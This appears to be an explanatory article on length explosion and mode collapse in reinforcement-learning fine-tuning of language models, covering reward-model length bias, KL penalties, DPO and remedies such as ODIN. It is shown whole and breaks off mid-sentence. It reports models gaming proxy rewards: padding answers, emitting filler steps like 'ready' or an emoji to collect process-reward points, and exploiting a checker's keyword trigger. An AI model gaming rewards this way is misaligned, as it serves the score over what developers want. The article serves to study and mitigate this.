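# Length explosion and mode collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

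## What are length explosion, mode collapse and proxy rewards?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. Later they usually fine-tune it, meaning they train the existing model further, by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring method rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is normally a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the developers want, such as helpful advice or sound mathematics, but may not match it.

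Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning often has two side effects. Outputs grow longer without getting better, which is called length explosion when severe, and the model narrows onto a few of the many acceptable responses, which is called mode collapse. Scoring errors explain much of both, but training on an error-free score can also lengthen and narrow a model's outputs, and sometimes a longer or more uniform answer is an improvement.

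### One round of training

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, written π. For a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the round of training that the common methods share. The algorithm takes a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses to each from the current policy. A reward function scores every response. The algorithm then works out each response's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected, and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

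advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes response y more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size. The next round samples new responses from the updated policy. In the simplest versions, the advantage is a single number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which part was responsible. If the better of two responses also happens to be longer, the update reinforces its length along with its content.

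A trajectory is everything the policy produces in one attempt. This is usually one response for a chatbot, but the whole episode for an agent, which is a model that works over many turns by running searches or code.

The two most used algorithms differ in where they get the "expected" score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come, and measures results against that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

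A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group of eight responses to a maths problem contains two correct ones, with correct responses scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the spread of scores within a group drives the update, and a group with equal scores contributes almost nothing, however bad its responses were.

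Both algorithms also limit the step using the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, the batch stops pushing the token's probability further that way. Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by the response's length, which affects how long wrong answers become.

### Where the score comes from

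In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a network that gives each response a number r, such that the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the first response scores one point higher, that probability is 73%. The reward model is a proxy in two ways. It only estimates what the raters would choose, and what they choose may differ from what is good for them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses the second problem, since a model can win approval by sounding confident even when it is wrong.

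Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. The resulting reward is still a proxy, although it looks much less like one and some researchers have treated it as exact. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such programs and found many sources of error. A checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and in one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Tests for code tend instead to accept wrong programs. Even a checker that never misjudges a final answer is a proxy if the developers want valid reasoning, because a lucky guess gets the same reward of 1 as a proof.

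A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. Its training labels mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, so it can in principle catch a correct answer reached by a lucky guess. But it is still a trained network and has the weaknesses of one. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, which suggests that much of the gain had come from wording.

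A model's own answers can also supply the reward. *TTRL* (2025), a method for training on questions without known answers, samples many responses to a question, takes the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that agrees with it and 0 to the rest. The majority answer is a fair proxy for the correct one when the model is mostly right, but the method rewards errors when the model is mostly wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this danger.

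The harm a faulty score does seems to depend less on how often it errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed learning. When the researchers made the checker wrongly accept responses containing the keyword "python", the model ended up solving only 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because it gave the policy too little advantage.

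### The KL penalty and what it aims at

Developers often add a cost for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The objective then becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy. This log ratio measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

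The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each response by e raised to the power of reward over β, then divides by the constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

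The constant Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, which makes the formula easy to use. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, A with probability 80% and B with 20%, and B's reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 1, the reward multiplies B's odds by e^0.1, about 1.1, and B's probability rises to 22%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e and B's probability rises to 40%. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and B's probability rises to almost 100%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that β = 0.001 is a common setting. At that setting, if two responses are equally probable under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

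If A and B score the same, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, the factor is e^0 = 1 for any β, and the odds stay at four to one. Making the penalty smaller or larger therefore won't improve the rarer solution's odds.

This describes the optimum, but a training run may stop well short of it or end up elsewhere. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) also reports that many implementations of GRPO omit the penalty by setting β to zero, and Lambert describes the same practice in the training of reasoning models.

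### Length explosion

A model might at first answer "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" with "100 °C." After a few hundred training updates, it might give the figure, explain air pressure, repeat the figure, add a table of altitudes, and still be checking the table when it reaches the 4,000-token limit. Its score would have risen throughout training, although nothing after the first line helps the person who asked.

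Length explosion is growth in output length, often up to the token limit, without a matching gain in quality. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters, trained on school maths problems, stopped ending its responses, which grew until they reached the maximum length. Under other settings, the same model's responses shrank to about ten tokens. Some papers, such as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), call the growth "length inflation". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, ranks exploitation of writing style, especially response length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

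Length is easy to measure, but it is hard to judge whether quality kept pace with it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average response grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end of training, the cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of responses. Responses grew with every verifier the researchers used for training on these questions, but they could not tell from their data how much of the growth was useful elaboration and how much was padding.

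### Mode collapse

If you ask a model a thousand times to suggest a name for a grey cat, it might offer Smokey, Ash, Misty, Pewter and dozens more before reinforcement learning, but Smokey 990 times afterwards. Smokey is a good name, so the problem is hard to see. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that a metric that grades one output at a time cannot detect this mode collapse, because each collapsed output is good by that metric.

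The usual measure of spread is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible responses to a prompt, where p is the probability of each response. Eight equally likely names have an entropy of 3 bits, and one certain name has an entropy of 0. This entropy describes a single prompt, but a policy can also lose variety across prompts. In the simplest case, it gives the same final answer, here called a template answer, to nearly every question, such as "12" for problems about apples, trains and compound interest.

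Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two losses with an identity from information theory. The total variety in a model's reasoning equals its variety within a prompt plus its mutual information with the prompt, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the question that produced it. If four equally frequent prompts each have their own two equally likely lines of reasoning, the total is 3 bits, made up of 1 bit of variety within a prompt and 2 bits of mutual information. If the model instead uses the same two lines of reasoning for all four prompts, mutual information drops to zero, but variety within a prompt is still 1 bit, so a monitor that tracks entropy within prompts shows no change. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. Other models lose variety within a prompt but keep mutual information, giving each question one fixed response that still fits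 it. In the worst case, a model loses both.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often look at variety through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice one draws a larger number n of samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the share of possible k-sized subsets that contain at least one of them:

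pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two ends of the scale can move in opposite directions, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. Training makes it certain of the first problem and hopeless at the second, and now both figures are 50%. A user who sees one answer is better off, and a user who can afford sixteen attempts is worse off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the first quantity reliability and the second coverage, and takes a rise in one with a fall in the other as the mark of a model that training has sharpened without expanding what it can do.

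### Faults of the reward, faults of the optimisation, and real gains

The same curve on a training dashboard can have different causes. If the reward model overrates long responses, training will make responses longer, and if it overrates a stock phrase, training will spread that phrase across responses. The remedy in both cases is a better reward.

A better reward would not have prevented mode collapse in the cat-name example. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that maximising expected reward alone leads to a model that produces only the single best response, and that people would not want such a model even if one response really were the best and the reward captured their preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective, with the KL penalty as a counterweight that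 developers have to tune. Length has a similar problem, because GRPO's division by response length affects the update even when the checker scores responses correctly.

In other cases, longer responses come with higher accuracy. During the training of *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, developers raised the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with several methods of length control and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length, so responses in a single run could plausibly keep growing past the point where extra length helps.

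Narrowing can also be an improvement. Wang and colleagues note that falling entropy may reflect a model that has become confident at its task, and variety in the result is undesirable when a sum has one right answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. But they add that some preferences concern the whole spread of outputs, such as the balance of men and women among the characters a model invents, and no single response can satisfy such preferences.

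## Why does training on human preferences make answers longer?

People comparing two answers from a language model pick the longer one slightly more often than the shorter one. In Anthropic's widely used collection of rated conversations, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a collection of rated summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on each collection. Although the differences in the training data were small, the models' answers were about twice as long as the ones people had rated.

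A comparison records which answer won, but not the length at which an answer becomes too long. If the longer answer tends to win at every length in the data, a model fitted to those comparisons may well give high scores to answers longer than any a rater saw.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one in the policy. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7% of the time, and a reward model learns exactly that. It will score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.23) is about 0.557. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the longer answer's odds by e^(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300. It therefore writes the longer answer nearly always, even though raters chose the shorter one 44.3% of the time. The reward model in this example makes no errors. Real reward models do make errors, and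 many of them have favoured length.

### How a reward model comes to overrate length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF lengthened answers, but mostly dismissed this as a by-product of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They ran the whole RLHF procedure on 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained on example answers, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains questions that call for long answers, with human raters' choices between pairs of answers. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, where users' upvotes decide which answer counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, so no person judged the answers.

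| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
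| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% to 63% of the preferences. The reward models depended on length far more than that: among answers to the same prompt, their scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. The highest correlation came from WebGPT, where longer answers were preferred least often, so the imbalance in the data can't fully explain the models' dependence on length.

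Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded the margin by which the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked correctly by a large margin, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked wrongly by a large margin. Length is easy to detect, while accuracy and usefulness are hard for a model of this size to judge. A small number of easy pairs seems to have shaped the scores of all the others.

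### What PPO does with such a reward

PPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets and more than doubled them on WebGPT. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, about half of the gain remained within bins, perhaps because the answers there started close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

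The WebGPT figure is limited because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left little to compare within a length bin. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain remained within bins. That share is larger, but length still accounts for most of the gain.

The researchers then threw the reward model away and trained the policy on a formula that depends on length alone:

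reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward scores an answer by how close it is to a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The resulting models were compared using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters by showing pairs of answers to commercial language models. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, it did one percentage point better than ordinary PPO.

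Simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Training for length had evidently changed the answers in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding such as repetition, so the policy reached the target length by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

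By this measure, a reward model trained on WebGPT's almost 20,000 human comparisons improved the policy hardly more than using token count as the reward did.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues first tried to hold length down by changing PPO. Tripling the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, cut the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. On RLCD the stronger penalty didn't shorten the answers at all. Larger coefficients kept training from converging. They also tried replacing every answer above a length limit with a random one from the same batch, but on Stack and RLCD the reward then never rose. Adding a length penalty to the reward also kept it from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD the length penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the answers won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's.

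In every run that did work, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. But rescaling the WebGPT rewards by their running mean and standard deviation produced answers that averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's 230-token answers. About a hundred tokens of the growth under ordinary PPO therefore made no difference that the simulated raters could detect.

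A moderate KL penalty does prevent more extreme lengthening. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.05 and again with no penalty. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

Changing the preference data worked better, though not reliably. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. This was the study's only clear success, and it shows that a reward model can learn something other than length from preferences.

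The same balancing didn't work on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Perhaps the WebGPT preferences contained little besides length for this model to learn, or the balancing discarded too many examples. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 after balancing. Another method added artificial pairs in which the losing answer came from a different question. It kept accuracy at or above its old level and lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43, but the policies trained on these rewards still wrote longer answers than the starting models.

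### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can train a reward model with a separate part that learns the preference for length, then discard that part. Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together. The main one had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so that it could learn little except crude features such as length. The two models' scores jointly predicted the human preferences, so the large model tended to learn less of whatever the small one captured. PPO then used only the large model.

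In one set of runs, responses averaged 513 tokens from the starting model, 689 after ordinary PPO and 586 after PPO with this reward. The new policy won 57% of human comparisons against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a win. The reward remained correlated with length, although the rank correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model and slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24, for another.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put the separation inside a single reward model. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its features, and a last layer, or head, takes a weighted sum of them as the score. ODIN has two heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length. Its training works as follows:

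1. The sum of the two scores has to predict the human preferences, just as the single score does in an ordinary reward model.
2. A second cost separates the heads. It equals |correlation of the quality score with length| − (correlation of the length score with length), measured over each batch. Its lowest possible value is −1, when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it perfectly.
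3. A third cost is the overlap between the two heads' weights, which is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles.
4. The quality head could satisfy both of these costs by setting all its weights to zero, so the method fixes the size of the weights.
5. Reinforcement learning uses the quality score and discards the length score.

On held-out data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Where they had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39% to 45%, so the model was still wrong more often than right on those pairs, even though reward had almost no correlation with length over the whole test set.

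GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers, and it tends to favour long ones. To account for this bias, the researchers trained many policies under different settings and looked at the best score each method reached at each average length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget and could add a length penalty and a limit on the size of the reward. Tuning alone had brought mixed results. A heavier KL penalty kept answers shorter but also lowered the score, a tighter limit on PPO's steps gained about 2.5 points, and the researchers found no simple rule for combining such settings. A small panel of eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to answers of about the same length from ordinary policies, which is evidence that doesn't depend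 on GPT-4.

ODIN's second loss term uses ordinary correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. In their experiments, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped. They then continue training the reward model so that its scores still predict human preferences but no longer correlate with this curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve is updated as the bias changes.

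With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer answer had won and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter one had won. When the researchers used the corrected reward model to relabel preference data and trained a policy on the new labels, its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the uncorrected reward model and 244 for ODIN. The policy also had the highest length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to adjust for the judge's estimated preference for length. The researchers did not try PPO, which they considered too resource-intensive, so the method's effect on a policy that keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score is still unknown.

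Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the stricter ideal that changing only an answer's length should not change its reward. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to produce, so their method enforces a consequence of this ideal that is easier to check. It sorts answers into bins by length and penalises any difference between the bins' reward distributions, whereas ODIN penalises only a linear trend. But if the long answers in the data really are better on average, this stricter condition would hide that.

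### Where current reward models stand

Newer reward models have largely lost the bias toward longer answers, and some now favour shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five open reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench2, a standard ranking. For each of a set of school maths problems, they prepared a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). They then checked how often each reward model scored a correct answer above the wrong one.

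The oldest of the five, built on a model called DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. Its choices depended on length rather than correctness. The four newer models did well with concise answers but lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when the correct answer was padded. The worst affected, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Developers had trained these models on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. The models often scored a padded correct solution to a school maths problem below a wrong answer, which is harder to defend than a dislike of padding.

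The bias was simple enough to remove from an already trained model. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal features over padded answers and over concise ones, treated the difference as the direction representing verbosity, and removed that direction from the features before computing the final score. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers recovered to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa's fell back to 46.6%, as expected if its earlier success had come only from length. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

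Reward models appear to have become less sensitive to length since 2023, when Singhal and colleagues measured correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and length within a prompt. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts and found an average magnitude of 0.10 across the five reward models. The two studies used much the same method, but with different prompts and answers from different models. A single figure for "length bias" can also mislead, because even its sign can depend on the prompts. The highest-ranked of the five models gave lower scores to padded maths solutions, yet its scores rose with length over the varied prompts and answers of RewardBench2, with a correlation of 0.27. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results don't show how long the answers of a policy trained on them would become.

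### Length bias without a reward model

Many developers do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Z term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves β times the log ratio as an implicit reward. DPO puts it into the reward model's formula for preferences and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the raters' choices. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

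−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). In effect, training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model.

Park and colleagues found length bias in DPO too, even though the policy writes no answers during DPO training. In PPO, the reward model has to keep scoring new answers, including kinds it never saw in its own training, and the policy can exploit its errors on them. DPO has no such loop. Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and compared its implicit reward with answer length. On the answers in the preference data, there was little or no relation. On answers that the trained policy wrote, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. A developer who had checked only held-out human data would have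 missed this bias.

Part of that figure may come from how the log ratio is calculated. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, and the terms are positive on average for text that the policy itself writes, so longer answers tend to have larger totals whatever the policy has learned about length. SamPO, a variant of DPO that Zhao and colleagues describe, normalises per token to counter this. But this effect on the implicit reward doesn't explain why the policy's answers doubled in length.

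Park and colleagues proposed adding α × (length of y_w − length of y_l) inside the brackets of the loss. This term accounts for some of the raters' choices by length alone, so the policy can fit those choices while learning less of a preference for length. Training then gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won and less to pairs in which the longer answer won. The method resembles ODIN but uses a fixed formula instead of the length head.

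At the same β, the length correction made answers much shorter and had no statistically significant effect on how often GPT-4 preferred them. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers if β is high, but then the policy stays close to the reference model and improves less. Compared with such a policy at equal length, the length-corrected policy with a lower β had a win rate nearly 20% better on the conversations and nearly 15% better on the summaries.

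Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the conversation data, and its win rate peaked at that point. After that, only the length and the distance from the reference model kept growing. The corrected run improved steadily over two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO first learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn the subtler features of a good answer.

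### Judges that favour long answers

Most of these experiments used a language model to judge which answer was better, and such judges share the reward models' bias toward longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate as judged by GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. A policy that has learned to pad its answers can therefore score higher with both the reward model and the judge.

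Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied why a language-model judge prefers long answers. They divided quality into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which usually grows with length. GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote them, under various instructions. Answers repeated three times over lost to the originals, as did long answers full of loosely related detail. Answers written under an instruction to be thorough beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. When told to be detailed, relevant and logical, GPT-4 beat its own normal answers 70% of the time. This judge therefore seems to reward added information more than length itself.

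The effect still distorts comparisons between models. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval, a common benchmark of 805 instructions, in which the judge compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They tested models of three sizes before and after DPO training, and DPO still improved them, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark. In one example, the question was whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose a long discussion while people chose the short reply. GPT-4 and the people agreed when the reference answer was of similar length.

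### Should length count for nothing?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that if longer answers often contain more information, raters are partly right to prefer them, and a reward model with no correlation to length may be the wrong goal. A request to explain something from the beginning needs a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic taste hot, so a method that suppresses length everywhere will do badly on the first kind of prompt. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN's, plus a third head that reads only the prompt and sets the weight of the length score.

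Bu and colleagues compared the methods on WebGPT, using a different base model from Singhal and colleagues. The ordinary reward model was right on 62.2% of pairs, a reward model trained on balanced data on 59.1%, and ODIN on 57.9%. The prompt-dependent model was right on 63.2%, with almost no overall correlation between reward and length. They also report that balancing and ODIN raised the error rate on "length-sensitive" questions from 19% to about 45%.

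That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the question called for. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on pairs where the longer answer had won, so a lower score on such pairs can mean that the model has stopped relying on length. Overall accuracy isn't neutral either. If raters sometimes choose an answer merely because it looks thorough, a reward model that makes the same mistake will score higher.

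The trained policies offer better evidence. Answers from the policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward averaged 228 tokens, against 261 with the ordinary reward. GPT-4o preferred the shorter answers in 37% of comparisons and the longer ones in 28%, with ties in the rest, although a bias toward longer answers should have favored the ordinary policy. The policy trained with ODIN averaged 206 tokens and won about as often as it lost (28% to 31%). The one trained on balanced data averaged 125 tokens, well below the starting model's 198, and lost clearly. A reward can apparently shorten answers too much, although GPT-4o's bias toward length may have exaggerated that loss.

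Zhao and colleagues aim for a correlation of zero but concede that nobody knows whether zero is correct, since people often rate detailed explanations more highly and sometimes ask for them. Fein and colleagues set a more modest standard, that wordiness alone should never lead a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a right one. This standard allows long answers when the length is useful. It is also easy to test in mathematics, because a correct solution can be padded and remain correct. Advice, essays and explanations have no such check, so someone has to judge whether the extra text was worth reading.

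## When can a length-linked reward make answers grow without limit?

A reward that sums scores for each step can keep growing with the length of the answer, since the thousandth step can add as much as the first. A reward model trained on human preferences may also overrate long answers, but it scores the answer as a whole, and each extra sentence tends to add less to that score as the answer grows.

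Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out the two objectives. Under an outcome reward, the final token earns a score R for the whole response and every other token earns zero, so training maximises the expected value of R. Under step rewards, training maximises the expected value of

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K

where K is the number of steps, which the policy itself controls. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no response can earn more than 1, whatever its length. If every step earns 0.2, ten steps earn 2 and a thousand earn 200, and growth ends only at the token limit.

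### Summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems with PPO. The reward combined a check of the final answer with scores from a process reward model, which rated every step between 0 and 1. They had labelled the steps for this reward model automatically, counting a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to finish the solution from that point reached the right answer. A pointless step in a sound solution usually doesn't prevent these attempts from reaching the right answer, so this procedure will tend to label it correct.

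During training, the responses grew longer and contained more steps. Gao and colleagues show one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence. It begins with headings that contain no working, such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Later steps are single words, such as "ready" (0.12) or "nothing" (0.13), or one emoji (0.20). The response earned a total of 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, it must have had at least 147 steps.

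Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and it fell further in later passes. Training the same model on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 30.6%.

The weights in the reward help explain this. The reward summed the step scores and added 5 for a correct answer, so 25 filler steps scoring 0.2 each earned as much as a correct answer. Filler is also easier to produce, because a policy can add the same empty steps to every response but has to solve each problem to earn the 5.

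### When a KL penalty holds growth back

Gao and colleagues report using a KL penalty with β = 0.1, which did not prevent the collapse. A hypothetical example shows when such a penalty can work. Suppose the reference model stops after each token with probability 0.01, whatever it has written so far. It produces a response of n tokens with probability 0.99^(n−1) × 0.01, and its responses average 100 tokens. Let the reward be c per token.

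The formula for the best policy, as in Korbak and colleagues, multiplies each of these probabilities by exp(cn/β). Each further token therefore multiplies the probability by

q = 0.99 × exp(c/β)

If q is below 1, long responses become steadily rarer and the mean length is 1/(1 − q). If q is 1 or more, they do not become rarer, the probabilities add up to infinity, and no best policy exists: for any policy, a longer-winded one does better even after the penalty. With β = 0.1:

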